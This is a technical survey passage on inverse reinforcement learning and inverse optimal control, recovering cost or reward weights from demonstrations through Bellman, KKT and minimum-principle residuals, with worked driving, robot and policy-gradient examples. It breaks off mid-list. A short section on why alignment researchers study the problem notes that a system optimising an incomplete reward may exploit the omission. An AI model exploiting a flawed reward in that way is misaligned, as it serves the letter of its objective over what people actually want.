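# Recovering reward or cost weights from demonstrations with Bellman and stationarity residuals

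## Inferring an objective from observed behaviour

Inverse optimal control is the problem of finding an objective for which some observed behaviour is the best possible. The term comes from control engineering, and machine-learning researchers call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning. The data are demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an agent's states and actions. Arora and Doshi (2021) give the example of using the recorded paths of cars on freeway entry ramps to learn how a typical driver weighs safety against speed in a difficult merge.

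Most methods assume that the objective is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as travel time and discomfort, with unknown weights. One family of methods finds the weights through optimality conditions, the equations that the best behaviour must satisfy. The recorded behaviour violates these equations under the wrong weights, and the size of the violation is the residual. These methods choose the weights that make the residual smallest.

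### The forward problem

The forward problem is to find the best behaviour for a given objective. It has two standard forms, one for decisions taken in steps and one for continuous motion.

The stepwise form is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts only γᵏ times its size, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent wants the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, and the value function V(s) is the largest such sum obtainable from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

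V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ], with the sum over all next states s′.

This equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1 (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). An agent acts optimally by taking a maximising action in each state.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a shop with room for two items. In each of three periods, demand is 0, 1 or 2 items, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each item ordered costs 1, and the shop also pays the square of the gap between stock and demand. The best policy, found by working backwards from the last period, is to order one item when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise.

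The continuous form is the optimal control problem. A state x(t), such as position and speed, changes according to the dynamics ẋ = f(x,u), where u(t) is the control. The agent chooses u to minimise a running cost g(x,u) integrated over a horizon of length T, sometimes plus a cost on the final state. Maximising a reward is the same as minimising its negative, so the problem can be stated with either costs or rewards.

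### Features and weights

Suppose that a driver moves a car 10 metres forward, from standstill to standstill, and cares about both time and comfort. Gentle acceleration is comfortable but slow. Gammelli and colleagues set out a control problem with this structure, in which the control u is the acceleration and the cost is

J = w₁ · ½T² + w₂ · ½∫u² dt.

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and the quantities they multiply are the features, which are known functions of what the driver does. In general, the features form a list φ(s,a), and the reward or cost is the weighted sum w·φ(s,a).

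This forward problem can be solved by hand. The optimal acceleration decreases linearly over time, from strong forward acceleration at the start to equally strong braking at the end, and the optimal duration satisfies T⁵ = 1800 · w₂/w₁. With equal weights, the manoeuvre takes about 4.5 seconds. If the driver weights time ten times as heavily as comfort, it takes 2.8 seconds.

Only the ratio of the weights matters. Doubling both doubles every cost but doesn't change which manoeuvre is best, so any method needs a normalisation, such as setting w₂ = 1 or making the weights sum to one. Without it, setting all weights to zero would make every behaviour optimal.

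### Two ways to solve the inverse problem

Now suppose the weights are unknown. An observer records that the driver took 4 seconds and was braking at 3.75 metres per second squared at the end.

A bilevel method is named for its two nested searches, an outer one over weights and an inner one over behaviour. For each trial set of weights, it solves the forward problem and compares the prediction with the record. With w₂ fixed at 1, setting w₁ = 1 gives a prediction of 4.48 seconds, which is too slow, and w₁ = 2 gives 3.90 seconds, which is too fast. Further trials converge on w₁ ≈ 1.76, where the prediction matches the record.

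A residual method skips the inner search. At the best duration, letting the manoeuvre run slightly longer must cost as much in time as it saves in discomfort. For this problem the balance is w₁T = ½w₂u(T)², where u(T) is the final braking. Putting in the recorded numbers gives the residual

4w₁ − 7.03w₂,

which is zero when w₁/w₂ = 1.76. The observer never has to work out what any driver would do.

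The shortcut works because the conditions are linear in the weights. For a recorded decision z under equality constraints h(z) = 0, the first-order condition is

Σ wᵢ∇φᵢ(z) + Σ λⱼ∇hⱼ(z) = 0,

where the multipliers λⱼ measure the pull of each constraint. Once z is on record, all the gradients are plain numbers. The weights and multipliers are the only unknowns, and both enter linearly. A long demonstration supplies many such equations, usually more than there are unknowns, and least squares then finds the weights with the smallest total residual. If the driver's acceleration did not follow a straight line, no choice of w₁ and w₂ would satisfy all the equations. The part of the residual that remains points to noise in the record or a mistake in the model.

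Avoiding repeated forward solutions can save a lot of computation. Li, Yao and Hu (2018), in *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem*, describe these solutions as a computational bottleneck in bilevel methods. For a Markov decision process, the number of operations in one sweep of the simplest solution method is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Rawat and Rust point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the situation.

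The residual method is less robust to noise than a bilevel method because it treats the recorded trajectory as exactly the one the agent chose, so measurement errors enter the equations directly. A bilevel method instead fits a whole predicted trajectory to the noisy points, but it is slower. In *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) propose a compromise. Their solver looks for the trajectory closest to the recorded one, as a bilevel method does, but it imposes the optimality conditions as constraints and searches for the weights and trajectory together. In simulations of a two-joint arm reaching for a target, it took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 seconds for a standard bilevel method. The test was small, with simple dynamics and no limits on the controls.

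### The optimality conditions

A necessary condition holds at every optimum but may hold elsewhere too. A sufficient condition guarantees an optimum. The difference matters for inverse problems because a zero residual in a condition that is only necessary does not prove that the behaviour is optimal for the recovered weights. Bečanović and colleagues note that a trajectory which passes such a test may be a saddle point, or even a maximiser of the cost. Five sets of conditions are in use:

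- The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, for optimisation under constraints, combine stationarity (no small permitted change improves the objective), feasibility (the decision obeys the constraints) and complementary slackness (an inequality constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero). They are necessary under mild assumptions about the constraints, and also sufficient if the problem is convex.
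- Pontryagin's minimum principle, for continuous control, requires the control at each moment to minimise the running cost plus the costate times the dynamics, where the costate measures how the remaining cost changes with the state. It is necessary, and sufficient only with extra convexity assumptions.
- The Bellman equation is both necessary and sufficient in a discounted Markov decision process, provided that it holds in every state and the agent always takes a maximising action.
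- The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. A smooth function that satisfies it everywhere, with the right final value, is the value function, which makes the equation sufficient. It is necessary in this form only where the value function is smooth.
- The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, for an agent that chooses better actions more often but not always. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that it has exactly one solution, so it fully determines the values and choice probabilities of such an agent.

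The guarantees for the Bellman-type equations assume that the equations are checked in every state. A demonstration visits only some states, so a small residual along one recorded path is much weaker evidence than a small residual everywhere.

### Reproducing, predicting and recovering

People who infer objectives want different things from the result, and a method can succeed at one aim while failing at another.

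The least demanding aim is to reproduce the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's reward. If the reward is a sum of features weighted by w, a policy's value is w·μ, where μ is the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy. When the learner's μ is within a distance ε of the expert's and w has length at most 1, their values differ by at most ε. This holds for every such w, including the unknown true one. The guarantee assumes that the learner faces the same task as the expert.

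Prediction requires more, because the situation changes. Suppose the driver now has to cover 40 metres. Copying the old four-second manoeuvre would leave the car 30 metres short, but the recovered ratio of 1.76 gives a predicted duration of 7.0 seconds. That prediction depends on having the right features. An observer who timed only the first manoeuvre might believe that the driver minds jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) rather than acceleration. With a suitable weight, a jerk-based model also reproduces the four seconds exactly, but it predicts 5.9 seconds for 40 metres.

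Economists usually infer objectives to make predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been so high and so stable that past data cannot show what a tax cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how people would buy and trade cars under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. Prediction is also the goal in route planning, where a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

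Recovering the true weights is the hardest aim. In the arm simulations of Bečanović and colleagues, some runs matched the trajectory well but not the weights. They attribute this to features that rise and fall together, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, because shifting weight between them hardly changes the best movement. Discrete actions cause a similar difficulty. In the last period of the shop example, ordering one item when the shelf is empty is optimal for any ordering weight between 0 and 1.2 times the weight on mismatch. More observations of that period would not narrow the range.

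An analyst can sometimes do without the true weights. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that some quantities computed from a reward are the same for every reward consistent with the observed choices. Data can therefore determine these quantities even when the reward remains undetermined. The analyst has to work out case by case whether a given prediction is one of them.

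### Origins

The oldest version of the problem comes from control engineering. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear feedback law for a linear system is optimal for some quadratic cost. Li and colleagues divide this question into whether such a cost exists and which costs fit.

Economists came to the problem through data on human choices. In a 1987 study, John Rust inferred the costs that a bus-fleet manager weighed in deciding when to replace engines. He used a bilevel procedure in which an inner loop solved the Bellman equation for each trial set of parameters, and an outer loop searched for the parameters that made the recorded decisions most likely. Economists call this structural estimation because it estimates the preferences behind the choices instead of only summarising the choices.

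In machine learning, the starting point is Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and proposed algorithms for choosing among them. They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and finding out what a natural system is optimising. The economic and machine-learning traditions developed separately for years, although Kang proves that their standard models of imperfect choice are the same model when their normalisations match.

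### Why alignment researchers study it

Writing down a reward by hand is difficult even for household tasks. Rawat and Rust cite the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, which has no obvious reward function. A reward that leaves something out can also do harm, because a system that optimises it may exploit the omission. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises learning what people want from what they do, instead of specifying it in advance.

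The inferred reward represents the person's preferences, and a machine should not adopt them as its own. A robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. The risks also depend on the aim. A system that copies people in familiar situations can rely on a guarantee that it will reproduce their behaviour, but one that optimises an inferred reward in situations no demonstrator has faced depends on how well the data determined that reward.

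## Stationarity residuals for decisions, plans and policies

A stationarity residual is the slope of an objective at the decision an agent took, in the directions the constraints allow. The decision can be a basket of goods, the whole sequence of controls in a reaching movement, or the parameters of a policy.

### The four KKT residuals

Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), worked out the method for single decisions. In a situation p, such as a list of prices, an agent picks the decision z that minimises Σ wᵢφᵢ(z,p), subject to inequality constraints gⱼ(z,p) ≤ 0 and equality constraints hₖ(z,p) = 0. The analyst knows the features and the constraints, and has a record of the decisions taken in several situations. Each record has four residuals:

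- inequality: max(gⱼ(z,p), 0), the amount by which the decision breaks a limit
- equality: hₖ(z,p)
- stationarity: Σ wᵢ∇φᵢ(z,p) + Σ λⱼ∇gⱼ(z,p) + Σ νₖ∇hₖ(z,p), with gradients taken with respect to z
- complementary slackness: λⱼgⱼ(z,p)

The multipliers λⱼ must be nonnegative, while the νₖ can have either sign. Keshavarz and colleagues assume a convex problem, so a decision is optimal if some choice of multipliers makes all four residuals zero. The first two residuals contain no unknowns and only check that the decision was permitted, so the weights have to be estimated from the last two.

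For example, suppose a driver would like to travel at 90 km/h, also wants to save fuel, and must obey a limit of 30 km/h. With the speed x in units of 30 km/h, let the cost be w(x−3)² + x², with x ≤ 1. The stationarity residual is 2w(x−3) + 2x + λ and the slackness residual is λ(x−1). If the driver is observed at x = 0.5, below the limit, the slackness residual is zero only when λ = 0. The stationarity residual is then 1 − 5w, which gives w = 0.2. If the driver is observed at x = 1, the slackness residual is zero for any λ, and every w of at least 0.5 fits, with λ = 4w − 2, so the observation gives only a lower bound on the weight the driver puts on speed.

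The slackness residual, like the stationarity residual, is linear in the weights and multipliers together, because gⱼ(z,p) is a known number once the decision is recorded. The method minimises a penalty on these residuals over all records, such as the sum of their squares, subject to λ ≥ 0 and any known limits on the weights. Because the residuals are linear, a convex penalty makes the whole problem convex, so every local minimum is global. Convexity is lost if the decision is also unknown, as when a solver searches for the trajectory and the weights together, because λⱼgⱼ(z,p) is then a product of unknowns.

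The choice of penalty affects the recovered weights when the residuals cannot all reach zero. A squared penalty gives large residuals a strong influence. A Huber penalty, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, reduces the influence of a few bad records.

### Trivial answers and normalisation

Like all-zero weights, nonzero weights that make the objective constant are useless, because the stationarity and slackness residuals are then zero for any data. For example, if one feature is the share of a journey spent on motorways and another is the share spent on other roads, the two always sum to 1. Equal weights on them therefore make the objective constant, and every route is optimal.

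Fixing one weight at 1 suits problems in which the analyst already knows part of the objective. In the consumer example of Keshavarz and colleagues, a shopper chooses quantities x of five products to minimise the bill p·x minus an unknown utility U(x). The bill has a known weight of 1, so the utility is measured in money. Stationarity then requires the marginal utility of each product bought to equal its price. The simulated shopper's true utility was a sum of square roots, which the fitted concave quadratic could not match exactly. Fitted to 200 observations, the model had a relative error of 5.4 per cent on the training data and 6 per cent on new data. The simulated shopper made no mistakes and the prices ranged only from 8 to 12, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would predict the choices of careless shoppers or choices at much higher prices.

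When no part of the cost is known, the analyst can fix the sum of the weights at 1 and forbid negative weights. Keshavarz and colleagues did this for a supply network with eight nodes. They recovered production and transport costs, up to a common factor, from 240 observations. The predicted production levels were off by an average of 7.8 per cent on the training data and 9.6 per cent on new data.

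Neither normalisation is safe in every case. Fixing a weight at 1 fails if the agent does not care about that feature, because no finite values of the other weights then give the right ratios. Fixing the sum of the weights excludes the all-zero answer but allows the constant objective in the motorway example, where the analyst has to drop one of the two features.

### A two-step plan worked through

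The same calculation applies to a plan, where an early action affects everything that follows. An agent starts at x₀ = 1 and can move the state twice, with x₁ = x₀ + u₀ and x₂ = x₁ + u₁. Its cost is

w(x₁² + x₂²) + u₀² + u₁².

The agent wants the state near zero but dislikes large controls, and w says how much the first concern matters relative to the second. The demonstration is u₀ = −0.6 and u₁ = −0.2, which gives x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2. A change in u₀ shifts both later states, while a change in u₁ shifts only the last. Dividing the two derivatives by 2 gives the residuals

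r₀ = w(x₁ + x₂) + u₀ = 0.6w − 0.6

r₁ = wx₂ + u₁ = 0.2w − 0.2.

The squares of the two residuals sum to 0.4(w−1)², so both residuals are zero only at w = 1. The cost is convex in the controls for any positive w, so the zero residuals prove that the demonstration is optimal for w = 1.

Now suppose that the second control was −0.3 instead of −0.2. The residuals become 0.5w − 0.6 and 0.1w − 0.3, which no single w can make zero. The answer then depends on choices that made no difference before. One is the normalisation. Another is whether the analyst substitutes the dynamics into the cost, as above, or keeps x₁ and x₂ as separate decisions with the dynamics as equality constraints, which adds two multipliers and two equations. Least squares gives the following ratios of state weight to control weight:

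| Procedure | Ratio for u₁ = −0.2 | Ratio for u₁ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, control weight fixed at 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Residual, weights sum to 1 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| Residual, state weight fixed at 1 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Residual with multipliers, control weight fixed at 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Bilevel fit to the two controls | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bilevel method returns 1 because no optimal agent of this kind uses a second control stronger than −0.2, and w = 1 is the weight that reaches this value and matches the first control exactly. The residual methods minimise slopes, and a small slope need not mean a small difference in behaviour. If the agent had w = 1 and made an error on the second step, all four residual versions overestimate how heavily it weights the state. Random measurement noise can also cause systematic errors in the weights.

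### When a zero residual proves little

If the same agent starts at x₀ = 0, it is already at its target state, so it does nothing, and x₁, x₂, u₀ and u₁ are all zero. The gradient of each feature is zero at this demonstration, so both residuals are 0·w + 0, which is zero for every w. The demonstration therefore gives no information about the weights. More demonstrations from x₀ = 0 would not help, but a single one from x₀ = 1 would.

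The analyst can detect this problem before trusting the result by checking the rank of a matrix. Without constraints, the residual has the form Mw, where each column of the matrix M holds the gradient of one feature across all the records. Exact data determine q weights up to a common factor when M has rank q − 1, because Mw is then zero along only one direction of w. In the two-step example with both weights unknown, M has the columns (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.6, −0.2), so its rank is 1, as required. At x₀ = 0 its rank is 0, which is too low. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, Pirotta and Restelli (2016) list other causes of low rank: constant rewards, duplicated features and features that never become active in the observed behaviour. They remove such features before estimating the weights.

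A different failure occurs at a stationary point that is not a minimum. The cost (x²−1)² has the derivative 4x(x²−1), which is zero at x = 0. The second derivative there is −4, so x = 0 is a local maximum, and the agent could lower its cost by moving in either direction. The minima are at x = 1 and x = −1. If the agent is observed at x = 0, the residual is still zero, which counts as a perfect fit.

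A second-order check, which looks at curvature, can tell these cases apart. With a second feature, the cost might be w₁(x²−1)² + w₂x². The slope at x = 0 is still zero for all weights, so the first-order condition doesn't constrain them. But the second derivative there is 2w₂ − 4w₁, so the point is a minimum only if w₂ is at least 2w₁.

Convex features and constraints rule out such points, provided that no weight is negative. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) shows that allowing negative weights can prevent a method from inferring a box-shaped obstacle from paths around it when the cost is also uncertain. When the two weights on path length could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the recorded paths also fitted an agent maximizing path length with no obstacle present, and the method learned nothing about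 the obstacle. With 20 unknown weights that all had to be positive, it recovered the obstacle exactly, so the kinds of behaviour the weights allowed mattered more than the number of unknown weights.

### From human walking to robot manipulation

A longer plan has more equations but the same structure. Puydupin-Jamin, Johnson and Bretl (2012), in *A Convex Approach to Inverse Optimal Control*, applied it to the paths that people take when they walk to a target. They modelled the walker as a unicycle, which moves forward at speed u₁ and turns at rate u₂, with the cost

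½ Σ τ(c·u₁² + u₂²),

summed over time steps of length τ. The unknown weight c sets the price of moving forward relative to turning, and the fixed weight on turning excludes the all-zero answer. Every time step supplies five equations, one for each of the three state variables and two controls. It adds only three new unknowns, the multipliers on the dynamics, which are costates in discrete form. Ordinary least squares solves the whole system without iterating.

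The unicycle's forward problem is not convex, because the heading enters through sines and cosines. A zero residual therefore no longer proves that the path is optimal. The inverse problem is unaffected, since the sines and cosines of a recorded heading are known numbers.

In simulation, the true value was c = 3.7, and the method took 0.032 seconds. Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues added noise to the recorded states and found that the estimate still approached the true value, though it needed a longer stretch of the path when the noise was larger. This was a mild test because they averaged 60 noisy recordings before estimating, which divides the noise by almost eight, and had only one weight to find.

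The real walkers have no true c to compare with, so the researchers tested whether the recovered weight could reproduce the paths. The predicted paths were roughly right, and a weight fitted to 15 walks predicted better than a weight fitted to one. The researchers attribute the remaining mismatch to the unicycle model and leave open under what conditions their method recovers a cost exactly.

Robots that handle objects need constraints as well as costs. A hand that opens a door must touch the handle, and a cost on the distance between them only makes that distance small, so a constraint is needed to make it zero. In *Inverse KKT* (2017), Englert, Vien and Toussaint treat contacts as equality constraints, and joint limits and collisions as inequality constraints. The cost is a weighted sum of squared features, such as joint accelerations and the position of the hand relative to the object.

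Englert and colleagues' method eliminates the multipliers before solving for the weights. The gradient of the cost along the demonstration is Aw, where the matrix A contains only recorded numbers. The multipliers can cancel any part of this gradient that pushes against an active constraint, but not the part along the directions that the constraints leave free. If P is the projection onto those directions, the loss is ‖PAw‖². Minimising it subject to w ≥ 0 and Σwᵢ = 1 is a convex quadratic program, which solvers handle quickly. Englert and colleagues criticise the least-squares method of Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues for lacking such restrictions. That method can return negative weights, and if no weight is fixed in advance, it returns zero for all of them.

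Removing the multipliers by projection drops the requirement that the multipliers of inequality constraints be non-negative. For the driver at the speed limit, the projection removes the only direction there is, so the loss is zero for every w, including w = 0.2, for which the driver would have chosen half that speed. Keeping the multipliers as unknowns, with λ ≥ 0, would have ruled out every w below 0.5.

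The method's main attraction is its speed. In a simulated task where a robot hand slid a box across a table to a target, it found 537 parameters from three demonstrations in 49 seconds. A bilevel method took 7,117 seconds and about 4,900 rounds of its outer search. The faster method's motions were also closer to the demonstrations, with a squared error of 0.00021 against 0.00542. Since the bilevel method minimises this error directly, its search evidently stopped well short of the best weights.

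Englert and colleagues then recorded demonstrations on a real two-armed robot, a PR2, by guiding its arm by hand. Two recordings of opening a door were enough for the robot to open it from new starting positions and to new angles. Two recordings of closing drawers, each on a different drawer, were enough for it to close all four drawers of the shelf. These experiments show successful prediction, but they can't show that the method recovered the "true" weights of the person guiding the arm, because nobody knows what those weights are.

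The method was very sensitive to noise. Englert and colleagues added random errors to optimal demonstrations of a simulated reaching task with known weights, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The error in the recovered weights grew steadily with the noise. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.00002, an arm using those weights no longer came within 1 centimetre of its target. They conclude that the method should be used only with optimal demonstrations, which is a strict requirement for data from people.

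Sometimes the analyst only wants a controller that performs as well as the original but needs less computation. Keshavarz and colleagues simulated a controller that solves a long planning problem at every step. They kept its known running cost and used the KKT residual to fit a simple quadratic stand-in for all future costs. After training on 100 steps, the new controller had an average cost of 173.4 over 1,000 steps, against 173.0 for the original.

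### Unknown constraints

A large residual can also indicate a constraint unknown to the analyst. Suppose the driver's weight is known to be w = 1. Without a speed limit, the driver would choose x = 1.5, but the recorded choice is x = 1. The slope there is −2, so going faster would lower the cost, and something must be preventing it. A limit at x = 1 with a multiplier of 2 fits the record exactly, but so does a weight of w = 0.5 with no limit. This is why most methods for inferring constraints assume that the cost is known.

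Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, consider unknown constraints of the form c·x ≤ d on the state of a linear system with a known quadratic cost. This problem is harder because the stationarity residual contains products of c and the unknown multiplier λ. The residual is linear in either one when the other is fixed, but not in both together. Their algorithm alternates between the two, solving a constrained least-squares problem each time. They prove that it converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best solution, so running it from several random starts can help.

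When the number of constraints is also unknown, the algorithm adds one at a time and stops when adding another barely reduces the residual. In a two-dimensional simulation with two true constraints, ten demonstrations gave better estimates than one, with or without noise. Demonstrations can reveal a constraint only if it binds in at least one of them. If the agent never comes near a wall, the wall's multiplier is zero throughout, so the wall does not affect the stationarity condition.

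Chou and colleagues more cautiously identify the states that are safe under every constraint that fits the data, rather than estimating a single constraint. To test a state, they assume it is unsafe and use a solver to search for any constraint and multipliers that still satisfy the KKT conditions. If none exist, the state must be safe. Handling unions of obstacles requires binary variables, so the problem is a mixed-integer program, which is generally much harder to solve than a convex one. The conclusions are provably correct if the demonstrations are locally optimal and the assumed family of constraints contains the true one.

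Using only first-order conditions limits what this method can learn. In one example with a box-shaped obstacle, two demonstrated paths ran along the box's edges, but an obstacle consisting of a line with no thickness explained both equally well. The method therefore could not mark any region as certainly unsafe. It could have inferred more if the paths were known to be globally shortest, because every shorter path would then have to pass through something forbidden. The proof also fails for imperfect demonstrations because, as Chou and colleagues note, nobody knows in general how the size of a KKT violation relates to the extra cost the agent incurred.

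Papadimitriou and Li compared the two methods in their two-dimensional simulation. Their own method found much more of the safe region, and both methods wrongly marked about the same amount of unsafe space as safe. Their method gives a single estimate without a guarantee, so it is better suited to planning where an occasional violation is tolerable.

### Policies that choose at random

A stochastic policy has no single best sequence of actions to test, and randomness in the environment changes each trajectory, so the analyst can instead treat the policy's parameters θ as the decision. The expected reward is w·μ(θ), where μ again holds the expected discounted total of each feature. Its gradient with respect to θ, called the policy gradient, is Dw, where column i of the matrix D is the gradient of μᵢ. This gradient is zero if the policy is optimal for the weights w.

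In a minimal example, an agent acts once by drawing a number a from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The two features are −(a−1)² and −a², which reward actions near 1 and 0 respectively. Their expected values are −(θ−1)² − 1 and −θ² − 1, with slopes 2(1−θ) and −2θ with respect to θ. If the observed mean is 0.25, the slopes are 1.5 and −0.5, and the stationarity condition 1.5w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 0 gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75 when they are normalised to sum to 1.

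For longer tasks, the analyst estimates D from the demonstrations in two stages. The first is to fit θ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. The second uses a standard formula for the gradient:

∇μᵢ(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗφᵢ(sₜ,aₜ) · Σₗ≤ₜ ∇log π(aₗ|sₗ) ],

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The inner sum credits each feature value to all the actions that came before it or with it. The transition probabilities don't appear, so the method needs neither a model of the environment nor a simulator.

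Pirotta and Restelli proposed two ways to find the weights. The general one uses a convex search to minimise the size of the gradient. The faster one works only when the reward is a weighted sum of features, and computes directly from D the direction of w for which Dw = 0. On a five-dimensional control task with ten trajectories, the direct method took less than 0.04 seconds, while the search took between 3 and 46 seconds, depending on the gradient estimator. On the mountain car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the direct method outperformed the other methods when there was very little data, but ranked in the middle when there was more.

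They also prove a bound on the error in the weights. Let ε be the largest error in any of the estimated feature gradients, and let ρ measure how widely these gradients spread out in different directions. If ε is less than ρ, the distance between the true and the estimated weights is at most

√(2(1 − √(1 − (ε/ρ)²))).

When ε is a tenth of ρ, the bound is about 0.10, and when ε is half of ρ, it is about 0.52. For comparison, the largest possible distance between two sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1 is about 1.41. Accurate gradients can still give a loose bound if they all point in nearly the same direction, because ρ is then small too. In a two-dimensional test, a plain gradient estimator with 1,000 trajectories gave worse weights than one with a variance-reducing correction and only 10 trajectories.

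The rank condition applies here as it does to plans. To determine q weights, D must have rank q − 1, so the policy needs at least q − 1 parameters. With fewer parameters, many combinations of features explain the policy equally well. Pirotta and Restelli suggest choosing the solution that uses the fewest features. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), use curvature instead. They construct all the rewards for which the policy gradient vanishes, then choose the one that most heavily penalises departures from the expert's policy. Under that reward the expert's policy is clearly the best choice, but the expert's own reward may not have had this property.

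Because of estimation errors, an estimated D usually has full rank, so no weights make Dw exactly zero, even for a perfect expert. Minimising the plain size of Dw treats all entries as equally reliable. In *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) instead account for the uncertainty of each entry in D. Their method looks for the most plausible true matrix for which some weights give zero gradient, and it can change uncertain entries more than certain ones. The search is no longer convex in general, but they prove that with n trajectories the expected error in the weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, if the true and corrected matrices both have rank q − 1 and the method knows the true uncertainties. In a simulated grid world with true weights in the proportion 1 : 100 : 0, the method came very close to those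 weights with 30 trajectories.

In an example from the same work, two experts cross a grid to the same goal while avoiding puddles. One always starts by going up and the other by going down. The first expert's data alone led to the wrong weights, but the algorithm found the right ones when it identified that both experts had the same reward and combined their data. One expert's behaviour can satisfy the optimality conditions for many rewards, and different behaviour that serves the same reward rules some of them out.

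Ramponi and colleagues also applied the method to 14 Twitter accounts to infer why users repost some messages and not others. The method sorted the accounts into three groups. In one, the weight on a post's popularity was 0.78, and the four members were a bot, a company and two HR managers. The result is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that each user has a 1 per cent chance of seeing any given message, and there were no true weights to compare it with.

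All of these methods assume that the expert has finished learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) instead observe an agent that is still improving. They assume that it updates its policy parameters in the direction of the gradient, so each observed change is proportional to Dw. The weights can then be recovered from the direction of these changes, before the gradient reaches zero.

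## Residuals along a trajectory, and when part of it is enough

In a continuous motion the agent makes a decision at every moment, so the stationarity conditions must hold at every moment. Pontryagin's minimum principle expresses these conditions as equations. The equations lead to a fast method for recovering the weights from a whole recording, and they can also recover the weights from a short segment if the motion in it varies enough.

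### The minimum principle

Suppose the state follows the dynamics ẋ = f(x,u), and the agent minimises the integral of the running cost w·φ(x,u) over time. The Hamiltonian combines the cost of a control now with its effect on later costs:

H(x,u,p) = w·φ(x,u) + p·f(x,u).

The costate p(t), which measures how the remaining cost changes with the state, has one entry for each state variable. If the control has no limits, every optimal trajectory has a costate that satisfies two conditions at every moment:

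- the costate equation, ṗ = −∂H/∂x
- the control condition, ∂H/∂u = 0

The control condition means that a small change in the control lowers the current cost by exactly as much as it raises the later cost. The costate equation links the costates at neighbouring moments.

Suppose an agent moves a point along a line with ẋ = u, and its cost is the integral of wx² + u². The Hamiltonian is wx² + u² + pu, so the control condition gives p = −2u and the costate equation gives ṗ = −2wx. If the recorded trajectory is x = e⁻²ᵗ, then u = −2e⁻²ᵗ and p = 4e⁻²ᵗ. Differentiating p gives ṗ = −8e⁻²ᵗ, which equals −2wx only if w = 4. Any stretch of the recording, however short, gives the same value of w.

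These are first-order conditions, so the recorded trajectory may be only locally optimal for the recovered cost. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) points out that a feedback controller computed from such a cost may therefore have no guarantee of how well it will perform.

### One Riccati equation and one least-squares problem

Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, turned the two conditions into an estimation method. They assume that the recording is exact but that the agent may be only approximately optimal. The method has three steps:

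1. Stack the unknown weights and the unknown costate into one vector, z(t) = (w, p(t)), and write v(t) for the costate's rate of change.
2. Move all terms of the two conditions to one side. Like the KKT residuals, the result is linear in the unknowns: r(t) = F(t)z(t) + Gv(t). The matrix F(t) holds the gradients of the features and the dynamics along the recording, and G picks out the rate of change in the costate equation.
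3. Find the z(0) and v(t) that minimise the integral of ‖r(t)‖² over the recording.

In the example above, with weights w₁ on x² and w₂ on u², the residual has the two entries ṗ + 2w₁x and p + 2w₂u.

For a given z(0), the third step is an optimal control problem with state z, control v, linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The standard solution uses the Riccati equation, a differential equation for a matrix P(t) that a computer solves backwards from the end of the recording. The smallest possible total residual is then z(0)ᵀP(0)z(0). Minimising this expression over z(0), with a normalisation such as one weight fixed at 1, is a least-squares problem.

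The method therefore solves a single linear-quadratic problem, however nonlinear the agent's dynamics are. Each additional demonstration of the same duration adds one unknown costate, and computation grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

### Tests on noise-free trajectories

Johnson and colleagues compared their method with three others on simulated data. One was a bilevel method that Katja Mombaur and colleagues had developed to transfer human walking to humanoid robots. The test used three systems:

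- a linear system with a quadratic cost, with random dynamics and weights in each trial
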